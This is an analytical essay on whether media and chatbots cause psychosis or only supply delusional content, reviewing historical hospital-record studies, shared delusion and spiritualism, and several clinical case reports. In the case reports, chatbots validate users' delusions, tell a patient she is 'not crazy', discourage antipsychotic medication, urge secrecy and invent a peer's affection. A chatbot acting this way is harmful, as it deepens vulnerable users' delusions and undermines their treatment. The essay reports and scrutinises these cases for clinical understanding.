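The longest series comes from Slovenia. Škodlar, Dernovšek and Kocmur (2008), in *Psychopathology of Schizophrenia in Ljubljana (Slovenia) From 1881 To 2000*, compared the content of delusions across periods, using 120 randomly selected records of schizophrenia patients admitted to the city's psychiatric hospital for the first time. Technical themes became more common after radio spread in the 1920s and television in the 1950s, as did delusions of outside influence and control. Religious and magical delusions were rarest between 1941 and 1980, when Slovenia was mostly under a communist government that suppressed religion, and became more common again after 1980, according to Time's *The Psychopathology of Schizophrenia*. This fall and recovery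 is stronger evidence that culture shapes the content of delusions than the rise in technical themes is, because doctors writing fuller notes over the decades could explain a steady rise but not a fall followed by a recovery.

Some of television's apparent effect on delusions of control in the Ljubljana figures may instead reflect a change in what doctors recorded. Television reached Slovenia in the 1950s, the same decade in which the ideas of the German psychiatrist Kurt Schneider spread among psychiatrists. Schneider had listed "first-rank" symptoms that he thought characteristic of schizophrenia, including the feeling that an outside force controls one's thoughts or actions. Škodlar and colleagues found that the share of patients with these symptoms then rose strikingly. The most likely explanation is that doctors had begun to ask about them and write them down. The sample is also small,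 averaging one patient a year.

Cannon and Kramer (2012), in *Delusion content across the 20th century in an American psychiatric hospital*, examined the records of 102 patients discharged from a Pennsylvania state hospital between 1913 and 1999. About three quarters had persecutory delusions. General persecutory delusions and delusions of being spied on were more common in patients discharged after 1950 than in those discharged before. No other theme differed significantly. Bokhari and colleagues cite this study as showing that delusions about radio, television, telephones and radar increased across the century, which is more than its statistical tests support. The result for spying is based on 12 patients, and Cannon and Kramer connect it with both new technology and the Cold War, which came in the same period.

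Cannon and Kramer also report an older comparison of patients from the same period. Among patients admitted to asylums in York between 1880 and 1884, about 35% of the Quakers had religious delusions, against 17% of the other patients. Both groups lived with the same technology and national news, but the content of their delusions still tended to differ with their upbringing.

In the largest recent study, Burns and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, read the notes of 228 adults who attended a day programme for psychotic disorders between December 2016 and May 2024, and coded every delusion they found. Of the 201 patients with delusions, 104 (51.7%) had delusions involving new technology. The most common belief, held by 40 patients, was that someone had hacked their phone, computer or wifi. Another 21 believed in hidden cameras, microphones or similar devices, and 11 had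 some version of the Truman Show delusion. One patient became frightened when the Twitter app was renamed X. Age made no difference, although the researchers had expected younger patients to have more of these delusions.

The odds that a patient had a technology-themed delusion rose by about 15% with each year of admission, which would roughly triple them over eight years. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 31% a year, so the odds may have risen by anywhere from less than a tenth to nearly ninefold over the whole period. Burns and colleagues also acknowledge that staff may have become more aware of such delusions over time and asked about them more often, as the Slovenian doctors probably did with Schneider's symptoms. The paper also gives two different counts of people with technology-themed delusions, 104 in the text and 77 in its table of patient characteristics.

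Even with these faults, the record studies and the York figures indicate that the content of delusions follows the culture, and the UCLA notes suggest that it can follow quickly. A theme also faded in South Korea. Burns and colleagues cite a study there that found fewer political persecutors in patients' delusions in the 2000s than in the 1990s, as the country became more democratic.

### From changing themes to harmless machines

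The Viennese psychiatrist Thomas Stompe and his colleagues put the historical argument into the title of a 2003 paper, *Old Wine in New Bottles?* Written out in full, and extended to chatbots, it has five steps:

1. The machines in delusions change with the technology of the day.
2. The motifs, such as being watched, controlled or specially chosen, stay the same.
3. If machines caused the illness, new machines should bring new motifs.
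4. So machines supply the content of delusions and do not cause the illness.
5. A chatbot is a machine, so it too supplies only content.

The first step is well supported. The second is roughly true if it means that the same kinds of delusion recur. Their frequencies do change, and persecutory delusions became more common in both Ljubljana and Pennsylvania during the twentieth century. The list of motifs also stays short partly because researchers sort delusions into a few preset categories, which makes the content look more constant over time than it is. According to The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research, studies often report delusional themes that appear in no manual or rating scale, especially when they compare cultures.

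The argument fails at the third step, because a machine could make more people ill without giving them a new kind of delusion. Suppose, for illustration, that radio had increased the number of Slovenians who became psychotic in the 1930s by a tenth. The hospital in Ljubljana would have admitted more patients, but a researcher who drew 120 records from its archive would still have had 120 records, with the familiar motifs in them. Everyone in these studies was already ill, because the studies drew on patient records. To find out whether a medium makes people ill, researchers have to count the patients against the population they came from and compare people who used the medium with similar people who didn't, which none of these studies did.

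They would also miss a medium that only hastened psychosis or made it worse. If television had brought some patients' first episodes forward by a year, their delusions would not show it. Severity is just as hard to judge from the archives. In Pennsylvania, the average hospital stay was over 12 years for patients discharged before 1950 and about two and a half years for those discharged later, presumably largely because of antipsychotic drugs and a policy of discharging long-term patients. If television had also kept people ill for a few extra weeks, this drop would have hidden the effect.

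Bokhari and colleagues conclude in their review that technology-themed delusions are new expressions of old motifs, but they admit that this framework is open to circularity, since any new technological theme can count as confirmation. If patients start to talk about AI, that can be read as new content from the culture, and if they go on talking about radio waves, as a sign that old themes last. Bokhari and colleagues say that a better test would require researchers to predict which themes will appear and disappear with which technologies, and that nobody has done this. Such a test would be useful, but it would only show where the content of delusions comes from.

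The history also contains possible counterexamples to the claim that a medium never does more than supply content. For *‘Internet Delusions’* (2005), Bell, Grech and colleagues asked local psychiatrists to refer patients with delusions about the internet, and described four of them. In one case, they concluded that the internet had a specific effect on how the illness came about. An Israeli team later reported three people with no psychiatric history who became psychotic during intense online relationships. The one case and the three later ones are limited evidence, and the judgements about cause belong to the clinicians who reported them, but a single sound counterexample would refute the claim.

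### Does technology do more than rename old themes?

Some psychiatrists think machines are more closely connected with psychosis than the comparison with wine and bottles allows. In *Delusions of technical alien control*, Hirjak and Fuchs (2010) described three patients who felt controlled by some modern technology, and compared them with older cases. They propose that the illness first changes how patients experience themselves. Patients' thoughts and movements may stop feeling like their own, and their bodies may come to feel like objects. They then find in technology an unusually good description of what is happening to them.

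Fuchs's essay explains the fit through four features of modern technology:

- Its workings are hidden. The user of a phone sees only what it does, much as a patient feels an influence with no visible source.
- It acts across distance and through walls, and so resembles the patient's feeling that the boundary between their mind and the world has gone.
- It produces convincing illusions, which suit a patient who already suspects that the world is staged.
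- It treats mental life as a mechanism or as data, which is how some patients have come to experience their own thoughts.

This would explain why patients often have delusions about televisions but rarely about toasters, which have no hidden workings and affect only the bread put in them. On this account, technology does more than give the experience a new name, because a demon and a microchip are not equally good descriptions of it. Some authors go further and argue that delusions about technology are a new form of delusion. Mason and colleagues found no consensus on this in 2014.

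Hirjak and Fuchs's account gives little support to the idea that technology causes psychosis. They propose that the altered experience comes first and the technical delusion grows out of it, much as Tausk thought. They say their view is consistent with treating technology as a pathoplastic factor, in Birnbaum's sense. Three cases also can't establish the order of events, especially when patients describe the early phase in retrospect and may do so in terms of the delusion they developed later.

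Bell and colleagues had a more practical reason to think the choice of machine matters. In two of their four patients, what the person knew about the internet seemed to limit the kind of delusion they could form. Mind Hacks' *Internet delusions* (2005), a blog post from the same research group, explains that this might be useful because a claim about a computer can often be checked, whereas a spirit can do anything, so no evidence counts against it. The fourth patient and a clinician used the internet together to test the patient's belief, and the delusion resolved. Tausk's patients, whose machines exceeded all human invention, would presumably have been harder to help in this way. So even when a technology supplies only the theme, the theme may affect how quickly someone recovers.

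### A medium that converses

The Swedish psychologists Carlbring and Andersson (2025) apply this history to chatbots most directly, in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*. They point out that people with psychosis have long worked books, films, music and new technologies into their delusions. In different decades, patients have believed that the radio, the television or a website was sending them personal messages. The two psychologists think chatbots continue this pattern and that the cases are most likely not a new diagnostic entity. They also see the clinician's task as unchanged, because the patient has still found meaning and intention where there is none.

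Carlbring and Andersson concede one important difference, though: "Books and films do not converse." They worry that a sycophantic chatbot can easily endorse a patient's delusions, which clinicians avoid doing. They conclude that the phenomenon is not new in principle but that interactivity may change the risk. Their paper is a commentary with two illustrative vignettes, so it does not estimate how large the change might be.

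The concession weakens the historical argument considerably. The comparison with radio and television shows that chatbots are unlikely to cause psychosis only if chatbots resemble the older media in whatever respect matters for causing it. If conversation does the harm, a century of experience with broadcasting is little evidence about chatbots. Bokhari and colleagues similarly place AI in the same long series of technologies, but allow that a chatbot's responsiveness may in some cases help to shape the delusion as well as supply its material. *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry*, a 2026 study of court decisions, calls continuous dialogue a qualitatively different feature of the new systems.

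This difference may matter for delusions in particular. Pappa (2025) examined 205 health records from south London that described the content of patients' delusions, and found that 83.4% of the delusions explicitly involved illusory social agents, meaning people or other beings with intentions towards the patient. The famous machines fit this pattern because there was nearly always somebody behind them, such as Matthews's gang of seven, Natalija A.'s professor, or Bill Gates in the case of the man with the broken computer. In many of the chatbot cases there is no hidden operator, because the user believes that the chatbot itself loves them or has chosen them.

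A chatbot could simply be very attractive material for a delusion, in which case it would still only supply the content. But earlier patients had to invent more of their delusions themselves. Matthews imagined everything the air loom did to him, and the man who brushed his teeth in 1955 was obeying an advertisement that every other viewer also saw. A chatbot writes new sentences in reply to one person's idea, and will keep doing so all night. The hospital archives contain no cases involving an earlier medium that did this, so they can't show how often it would make someone ill.

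## Can a partner who answers back pass on or create a delusion?

Cases in which the patient got an answer are closer precedents for a chatbot than the radio, which cannot reply to its listener. Since the nineteenth century, doctors have described people who took over a delusion from a relative, and others who went mad while corresponding with the dead. The three Israeli patients who became psychotic during online relationships are a more recent example.

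### One delusion in two people

In 1877 the French psychiatrists Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret coined the term folie à deux for shared delusion. Psychiatrists call the person who had the delusion first the primary and the person who adopts it the secondary. *Folie a Deux*, a case report from a medical ward, lists the conditions that Lasègue and Falret thought necessary. The primary is more active and intelligent than the secondary and imposes the delusion on them. The two live closely together with no outside influence. The delusion is also fairly plausible and draws on ordinary hopes and fears, as when a mother convinces her daughter that a lawyer is hiding the family's inheritance.

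In a recent Hungarian case, a 68-year-old woman and her 38-year-old son, living in rural isolation, shared a delusion about their bodies, refused solid food and lost weight. Andrea, Zsuzsanna and Ibolya Anna (2026) classify the case in *Folie à deux* as an "imposed" psychosis, the kind Lasègue and Falret had in mind. Psychiatrists also recognise "simultaneous" psychosis, in which two people fall ill at about the same time and neither has necessarily influenced the other.

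*The nosological significance of Folie à Deux* (Arnone, Patel and Tan, 2006) provides the best figures. It compares 42 pairs of people with shared delusions, published between 1993 and 2005, with 61 pairs from an earlier review covering 1942 to 1993. Social isolation was reported in 27 of the 42 newer pairs and in more than four fifths of the older ones. In all but one of the newer pairs, the two people belonged to the same family. But 22 of these pairs were married or cohabiting couples, and shared genes can hardly explain why those partners had the same delusion.

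The two people nearly always had identical delusions, but hallucinations carried over less completely. In 13 of the 25 newer pairs with hallucinations, the secondary had the same type in a weaker form. Beliefs are presumably easier to pass on in conversation than perceptions, which fits the chatbot reports, where delusions are common and hallucinations are rare.

### Separation as a treatment and a test

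The traditional treatment is to separate the pair, which also helps test the cause. If the secondary gives up the delusion after a few weeks apart, without medication, then contact with the primary was probably keeping it going. *Folie a famille* (Srivastava and Borkar, 2010) describes a family of five in which one member had schizophrenia and the other four came to share his persecutory delusions. A temporary separation weakened the other four's delusions.

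Doctors seldom try separation on its own. Of the 42 secondaries in the newer review, eight received separation alone and 13 received separation with medication. We can't tell from these figures how often separation alone was enough, because they count treatments rather than recoveries. Schopfer and Eshmawey (2022), in *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age*, describe a mother and daughter who had lived in near-total isolation for ten years. The hospital put them on different wards and also gave them drugs and supportive therapy. The mother recovered fully and the daughter partly, but nobody can say which treatment was responsible. Kumar, Subramanyam and colleagues (2005), in *Folie à deux*, say that most patients need several treatments.

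Arnone and colleagues conclude that separating the pair is often not sufficient. Their best evidence is their earlier paper, which showed that the symptoms do not always disappear when the pair are apart. The frequent use of medication is weaker evidence, because a doctor who prescribes an antipsychotic on the first day never learns whether the patient needed it.

Separation also tests only what maintains a delusion, not what started it. A wife who got a delusion from her husband may keep it after he has gone. Recovery after separation is therefore fairly good evidence that the partner had an influence, but failure to recover is poor evidence that the partner had none.

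Many secondaries also had an illness of their own. In the newer review, 12 of the 42 had another diagnosis, including six with schizophrenia. In the older one, 48 of the 54 with available information had another diagnosis, such as depression, dementia or intellectual disability. Arnone and colleagues suggest that living with the primary may only have determined when these people became ill, and that they would have developed a psychiatric disorder anyway.

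That is plausible for the six with schizophrenia. It is less plausible for someone with dementia, who may be easy to persuade without already developing a persecutory delusion. Arnone and colleagues also argue that primaries and secondaries were about equally susceptible, since they found no significant difference in family or psychiatric history. With only 42 pairs and incomplete reporting, they could easily have missed a real difference.

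Nobody knows how many people live with a deluded relative and never come to share the delusion because, according to Andrea and colleagues, too few cases reach treatment. Cases of shared delusion show that close contact can sometimes give a person a delusion, or at least its content, but they can't be used to estimate the risk.

### Strangers on the other side of a screen

*Internet-related psychosis* (Nitzan et al., 2011) describes three Israeli patients whose symptoms appeared while they were absorbed in online communication, such as Facebook or chats. None had a history of major psychiatric disorder, though they may have had milder problems. Each described a "hyperpersonal" relationship with a stranger, one that feels more intimate than it would face to face. They also described mistrust of the stranger's identity and aims, a blurred sense of their own boundaries, and unwanted exposure.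 They had little experience with computers and struggled to interpret what they read.

According to Big Think, the relationships began well and ended in hurt and a sense of betrayal. The patients' delusions concerned "the person behind the screen" and their connection through the computer. The patients can't simply have copied these delusions from the stranger, as a secondary copies a primary. A delusion can therefore form around a relationship even if the other party isn't deluded, which makes these cases a closer precedent for chatbot users who come to believe that the chatbot loves them.

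It is unclear whether the relationship caused the psychosis. Bokhari and colleagues note that the patients shared loneliness or a recent loss, which might have led them to the stranger and separately made them ill. Their computer use also intensified as their symptoms got worse, so it may have been partly a sign of the illness. If the relationship did set off the psychosis, the harm may have come from the betrayal, as it might after any painful break-up. Nitzan and colleagues conclude only that features of online communication "might contribute" to psychotic experiences. Their evidence includes the patients' own explanations, and they did not compare the patients with lonely people who had similar relationships and stayed well.

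### Letters from the dead

Nineteenth-century spiritualists believed that the dead answered questions by rapping on furniture, tilting tables or guiding a person's hand as it wrote. Many doctors thought the practice drove people mad. Burlet's *On "Spiritualism" as a Cause of Insanity* (1863) described patients at an asylum in Lyon. One, a 29-year-old dressmaker, attended séances and then began shutting herself in her room to question the spirits and write down their answers. Five months after her first séance, she was hearing voices that ordered her to attack her mother's customers, and she insisted she was the Virgin Mary.

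Another patient, a seamstress of 43, had nursed a beloved uncle until he died in January 1862. A medium then produced a letter in which the uncle asked for a clock, because time passed slowly in Purgatory. She brooded over the letter for a week, and in February she became manic, sang war songs and talked of visiting the Empress. Burlet blamed the letter. He knew that the songs and the Empress had nothing to do with spirits, but he argued that the theme of a delusion is often unrelated to its cause. He was right, but that leaves only the timing as evidence for his view, and she had fallen ill soon after her uncle's death as well as soon after reading the letter.

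By 1877 the English psychiatrist L. Forbes Winslow was claiming that spiritualism had put more than 10,000 people into American asylums. Newspapers as far away as New Zealand repeated the figure, including the Oamaru Mail in *Spiritualism and Insanity*. Eugene Crowell, a physician and spiritualist, wrote to asylums and published statistics to the contrary, as Alvarado and Zingrone (2012) recount in *‘The Pathology and Treatment of Mediomania’, by Frederic Rowland Marvin (1874)*. The novelist Arthur Conan Doyle, also a spiritualist, reported in a 1920 letter, *Spiritualism and Insanity*, that Crowell had found 45 spiritualists of both sexes under treatment, and 215 clergymen among 32,313 male patients. These figures don't give the proportion of patients who were spiritualists, because the 45 include women and the 32,313 do not.

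Conan Doyle also quotes an 1879 count by the *British Medical Journal*, which found that a year's reports from American state asylums attributed four of 14,550 cases to spiritualism. This makes 10,000 look absurd, but the doctors' opinions affected the low counts as well as the high ones. In 1853 a medical notice, *Spiritual Rappings*, had reported 20 such patients in one Ohio asylum. Perhaps fewer spiritualists were falling ill by the late 1870s, or perhaps doctors had begun to record the cause as "grief" or "heredity". A doctor who regarded the belief itself as madness would have readily attributed cases to it. *A Death-Blow to Spiritualism*, an unsigned journal article of 1877, held that sincere believers were of unsound mind and that those who persisted belonged in an asylum.

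Winslow later withdrew his claim. In a letter of 1912, which Conan Doyle (1919) supplied to the press in *Spiritualism's Peril*, Winslow explained that he had been young and had had one patient, "a lady of title", whose mind he thought spiritualism had unhinged. Her case had apparently led him to believe there were thousands like it.

Some of his contemporaries suspected that the causation ran the other way. *1879 Moral & Physical Causes of Insanity*, from Inmates of Willard, quotes an 1879 textbook by Bucknill and Tuke in which religious anxiety and excitement are the assigned cause of 3% of admissions. The textbook adds that in many instances this was really the first symptom. The French psychiatrist Pierre Janet also regarded mediumship as a symptom of illness, according to Psi Encyclopedia's *Mediumship and Pathology*. The asylum figures are good evidence against a vast epidemic, but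 they can't show whether the séances harmed the dressmaker.

### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

Isolation is the feature of shared delusion that applies best to chatbots. Someone who talks to a chatbot for six hours a night and has stopped seeing friends may be as cut off from other opinions as the mother and son in the Hungarian countryside. Unlike a human partner, a chatbot is always available and never meets a neighbour who might raise a doubt. But a primary never wavers, whereas a chatbot may agree with a theory one day and list its errors the next.

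The dependence found in shared delusion is only partly present with chatbots. A daughter who relies on her mother for food and shelter risks a great deal by disagreeing with her. A chatbot user can close the app, but may still have a strong emotional dependence on the chatbot. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man with psychosis who called his chatbot Noah and "the only person that understands me". It endorsed his belief that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip his medication. His doctors borrowed principles from the treatment of shared delusion, but they restricted his use of the chatbot and started a long-acting injection at the same time, so his improvement can't be attributed to the separation alone.

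The comparison fails most clearly over who has the delusion first. In the classic cases, a person who holds the delusion persuades someone who doesn't. A chatbot has no conviction to pass on. Nadia, the invented student, brought it a pattern in the primes, and it gave the pattern back to her with additions. If either of them resembles the primary, it is Nadia, and the chatbot is more like the secondary, who elaborates on the delusion in Lasègue and Falret's description.

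On the classic account, separation cures the secondary but not the primary, who has an independent illness. If Nadia is like a primary, taking away the chatbot should not cure her. If users often recovered without other treatment soon after losing their chatbots, they would resemble secondaries, which would be evidence that the chatbots had contributed to their delusions.

The question for someone like Nadia is whether a primary gets worse when somebody believes them. Research on shared delusion offers little evidence on this because it has mostly examined what happens to the secondary. Arnone and colleagues record the primaries' diagnoses and treatments, but not whether their delusions grew stronger once a relative had accepted them. Dohnány and colleagues borrow the old name for shared delusion in their term "technological folie à deux", but they mean a feedback loop between user and chatbot,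 not the transfer of a fully formed delusion.

The classic pattern fits better if the chatbot introduces the idea. Suppose a user asks for help with a cover letter and, weeks later, the chatbot writes that it has become conscious and has chosen him. He did not believe this before, but he may become completely convinced of it. Unlike a human primary, the chatbot would then have passed on a delusion it did not hold.

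Spirit writing is closer to a chatbot in this respect, because the answers the patient receives do not come from a second deluded person. The physiologist William Carpenter argued in 1877 that people who got answers from tilting tables were unconsciously moving the tables themselves, and that the answers expressed ideas they already had or had forgotten. On that view, the answers that the dressmaker in Lyon received probably came from her own mind. A chatbot also returns the user's ideas, but it adds facts, arguments and phrasing that the user could not have produced alone, so it can build up a delusion in ways that spirit writing cannot.

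The speed is different too. Secondaries in the newer review had lived with the primary's psychosis for about six years on average, whereas many accounts of chatbot users describe a change over days or weeks. The secondaries' exposure ranged from no time at all to 28 years, and it doesn't show how long they took to adopt the belief. Even so, if a chatbot did in three weeks what typically takes a husband or mother years, either it was far more persuasive than they are or the user was already close to becoming ill. The second explanation assumes less, and it fits the cases of secondaries who turned out to have schizophrenia.

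## How strong are the published case reports?

If a chatbot keeps a delusion going, the user should improve after losing access to the chatbot, and might fall ill again after going back. Doctors have published a handful of case reports in which readers can look for this pattern. A case report is more informative than a newspaper story because a clinician has examined the patient and has usually looked for other causes. But it describes only one person, with nobody for comparison. It can establish the order of events and list other possible causes, but readers still have to judge what would have happened without the chatbot.

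### A woman looking for her dead brother

The first detailed report came from San Francisco. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who took the antidepressant venlafaxine and the ADHD stimulant methylphenidate. She had a history of depression and anxiety but had never been manic or psychotic. She had worked with language models and understood them well, but had never used a chatbot.

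She first tried ChatGPT after a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. Some of her questions were mundane, but others were about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier. She wanted to know whether he had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". During another sleepless night she gave the chatbot details about him and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace him and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. It also listed many traces he had left online and wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". As she grew more convinced, it told her that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something". Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and talking fast. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with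 her brother.

Her doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics in turn. Her delusions resolved completely on the third, and she went home after a week.

Pierre and colleagues read the chat log, which is the best evidence in the report. They conclude that the chatbot "clearly played a facilitating or mediating role" in forming her delusions and was not just their object, as a television might be. The log supports this conclusion for the content of the delusions. The chatbot introduced the resurrection tools, and it reassured her when a friend would probably have told her to sleep. But the idea that she was supposed to find her brother was her own, and she had it after 36 hours without sleep. She may already have been falling ill when she typed her first question about him.

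The exposure was also very short, apparently about two nights. A stimulant, an antidepressant and lost sleep can bring on mania in a susceptible person with no chatbot involved. Pierre and colleagues think she had either a brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis fuelled by lack of sleep. In Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, Amandeep Jutla, a Columbia University neuropsychiatrist who was not involved in the case, says the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause. That is surely right, but it could still have been one of the causes. That depends on whether she would have been in hospital that week if she had spent the same two nights going through her brother's old emails.

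Her relapse looks at first like better evidence. After she went home, her outpatient psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and the antidepressant. She went back to using ChatGPT, named it Alfred and had it act as a therapist. Three months later, after losing sleep on a flight, she again believed that she was in contact with her brother, and that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She returned to hospital, restarted the antipsychotic and left after three days.

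When doctors suspect that a medicine causes a rash, they can stop it, wait for the rash to fade and see whether it returns with the next dose. This test works only if little else changes. Before her relapse, she had gone back to using the chatbot, but she was also taking the stimulant and the antidepressant again, sleeping badly and no longer taking the antipsychotic. ChatGPT had also switched her from GPT-4o to GPT-5, a newer model she found "much harder to manipulate", and according to Pierre and colleagues the second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. If a chatbot's agreement had been essential to her psychosis, she should have stayed well. Perhaps the first episode had left her with a belief that a few nights of poor sleep could revive. Even so, the relapse is stronger evidence for the role of sleep and medication than for the role of chatbots.

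Later summaries omit some of these details. *Characterizing the spiral* lists the case as demonstrating a relapse when the patient resumed using the chatbot after stopping her antipsychotic, but leaves out the stimulant, the antidepressant and the lost sleep. The best-supported claim is the narrower one that, in the first episode, the chatbot helped build the delusion and probably made her more certain of it. Pierre and colleagues call the psychosis "new-onset", but that term describes her history, not the cause of her illness.

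### Mania after a weekend's worth of drugs

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history and no known family psychiatric history. At a recreational event he took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, some liquid psilocybin, roughly a gram of ketamine, two lines of cocaine and four beers. Over the following week he was euphoric, approached strangers and slept for about five hours in six nights. He also talked at length with ChatGPT for what he called "post-psychedelic integration". He came to believe that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that scientists should study its link with AI. His partner and a friend took him to an emergency department in London.

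He later gave his doctors a transcript, which starts after the drug use and ends with him in the emergency department, about to be detained. When he asked whether he had "completed life", ChatGPT wrote that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, it told him that he was not broken but expanding. When he asked why he was in hospital, it suggested that other people could mistake an experience as intense as his for a mental health crisis. It also gave him some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to publish an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts.

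Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the likelier cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The drugs came first, and the symptoms and heavy chatbot use then appeared together, which supports their view. But the drugs explain the start of the episode better than its length. The patient was neither intoxicated nor in withdrawal when he reached hospital, and he was still hypomanic (mildly manic) weeks later. The chatbot could have helped to prolong the episode, but so could lack of sleep, his gambling debts, stress at work, or a bipolar disorder that only longer follow-up would reveal.

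The withdrawal test is also inconclusive. Staff wrote "no ChatGPT" into the patient's care plan, and over two weeks his sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas faded. But during those two weeks he also took the antipsychotic olanzapine and sleeping tablets, saw a psychologist, and lived on a ward without psychedelics.

There is better evidence that the chatbot interfered with his treatment. He refused olanzapine in the emergency department, citing advice from a chatbot, and the transcript does contain replies that discourage him from taking it. We can therefore link a particular refusal to the words that may have caused it. But he refused olanzapine again during a later stay in a private hospital, after his care plan had restricted his chatbot use, so he may not have wanted the drug regardless of the chatbot's advice.

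The patient called what happened a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". He also reports putting the same prompt into a different language model and getting a suggestion to speak to a doctor. This shows that a chatbot could have answered him differently, but he might not have listened, because he says he was ignoring his family, friends and doctors at the time.

### A Danish student with few of the usual risks

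The most important case for the causal question comes from Denmark. Østergaard, whose 2023 editorial first raised the hypothesis, co-wrote the August 2026 report with the patient's psychiatrist. The patient was a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He took no drugs, drank little, and generally slept about eight hours a night according to his smartwatch. He had a girlfriend, friends and a master's thesis to finish.

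About three months before his hospital admission, he uploaded some 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. The answer impressed him so much that he felt the chatbot knew him, and he began writing to it far more. Over roughly four weeks he came to believe he belonged to a secret resistance movement, "the Herd", with roots at the beginning of the universe. He also believed he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from the tariffs the United States had announced in April 2025. ChatGPT confirmed these ideas, connected them with the news and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him.

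His family first noticed a change eight weeks before the admission, when he was elated and unusually talkative on a trip. He saw a psychologist occasionally and seemed to improve a little, but then got worse. He spent two days roaming the grounds of the national parliament until the security service asked him to leave, and he contacted several prominent politicians to offer his help. In hospital he threw water at a doctor, and staff detained him and gave him one injection of a sedative. He left on the fifth day at his own request, with a prescription for olanzapine that he never took. Three weeks later his delusions had gone, and after seven months he was well and working full time.

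Østergaard and his co-author accept that nobody knows what would have happened without ChatGPT. They then say they fully agree with the patient, who is certain he would never have fallen ill without it. This claim is account (a) from Nadia's list, the most demanding of the six.

Much of the evidence points to some causal role. Drugs and severe sleep loss, the main rival explanations in the San Francisco and London cases, are absent or weak here. The order of events also fits, with ordinary use first, then the diary, then the strange beliefs, and only then a change that other people could see. The psychiatrist read the whole log, so did not have to rely on the patient's memory of it. But four things weaken the conclusion.

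**His other stresses were serious.** A close relative was dying, both his parents had just learned they were seriously ill, his thesis was due, and a foot injury kept him from regular exercise. The report describes him as "merely going through a stressful time", which seems an understatement. Such stress could have contributed to a first episode of mania and, separately, could have led him to ask a chatbot for advice about his life.

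**A clean history is weak evidence of low vulnerability.** Bipolar disorder commonly begins in early adulthood, and everyone who has it once had no history of it. Some patients also have no known affected relatives. Seven months of good health can't rule out a recurrent illness. If the patient has another manic episode in three years without a chatbot, the first will look much more like the beginning of one.

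**Nobody knows exactly when the illness began.** The family's eight weeks date from when they noticed it. By then he had probably been developing his ideas with ChatGPT for about a month, and it is unclear whether he was already becoming ill just before that. A student under strain might well upload his diary to a chatbot out of curiosity, but 200 pages is a lot, and he might already have been slightly elated. The mundane messages from before the upload are evidence against this but don't rule it out, since a person can feel changed for some time before writing anything odd. His sleep is also less certain than the smartwatch figure suggests, because his family thought he was sleeping less than usual on the trip.

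**He seemed to improve while he was still using the chatbot.** In hospital he kept writing to ChatGPT, and it kept confirming his beliefs, while the staff saw his delusions become less intense. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that the chatbot's agreement was sustaining them, because he later explained that he had still been psychotic when he left and had known what to say to get out. He recovered at some point in the next three weeks. The report does not give the date he stopped using ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether he recovered before or after that. The chatbot may also have helped to start a mania that then ran its own course.

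The patient's explanation of his illness took its final form after he had read about other people with the same explanation. On the day he arrived, he mentioned that some of his ideas had developed in conversation with ChatGPT, but nobody asked him more about it. About six months after leaving hospital, he read a newspaper article about American cases. The journalist had looked for a Danish case and found none, so he got in touch, and his psychiatrist then read the log. His remark on the first day is good evidence that he did not invent the connection afterwards, but neither he nor a doctor can observe whether he would *never* have fallen ill without ChatGPT.

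This is the best published evidence that a chatbot can help to bring on an episode in a person with no known history, but it doesn't support a much stronger claim. The same facts are consistent with the illness of both parents making him manic the following winter even without the chatbot.

### Patients with another likely explanation

In three other reports, the patient was already ill or had another obvious reason to become ill. These reports are less useful for deciding whether chatbots start psychosis, but two of them give some idea of what chatbots do once it has begun.

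Palaniyappan and Krishnadas describe the case with the clearest order of events in this literature. A 19-year-old came to a clinic for first-episode psychosis because he was withdrawn, behaved oddly and believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. Doctors prescribed the antipsychotic paliperidone. Six weeks later he had improved little, and his time online had grown from a few hours of games and social media to most evenings alone with a chatbot he called Noah. His heavy use of the chatbot began after the psychosis did, so it can't have caused the onset.

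The chatbot, Noah, may have caused some of the treatment failure by encouraging the patient to skip doses. A long-acting injection left him no tablets to skip. Over about three months on the injection, his conviction weakened, and his stability closely followed his acceptance of the injections, as one would expect if missed tablets had been the main problem. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas rightly caution that he might have skipped tablets anyway because he did not think he was ill. They do not mention reading a chat log. A peer-support worker who had won the patient's trust found out how much he was using the chatbot.

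*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to a London emergency department after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, bizarre behaviour and confusion that came and went. She had a fast pulse and a low fever. She believed she had special importance and that other people could pick up her thoughts, and she heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of chatbot messages going back three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that a peer she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

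Fever and fluctuating confusion can be signs of a physical illness affecting the brain. The girl had extensive tests on a children's ward, which found no underlying physical disease. Aquilina still thinks the girl probably had a viral infection at the time. She had also been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. The tests make a serious hidden disease unlikely, but they don't rule out the virus, the caffeine or the insomnia as contributors. Her manic symptoms resolved in three weeks with olanzapine, a short course of sedatives and intensive treatment at home. About two months after she first came to hospital, she became depressed and was diagnosed with bipolar disorder. Her family history of mood disorder had probably predisposed her to it.

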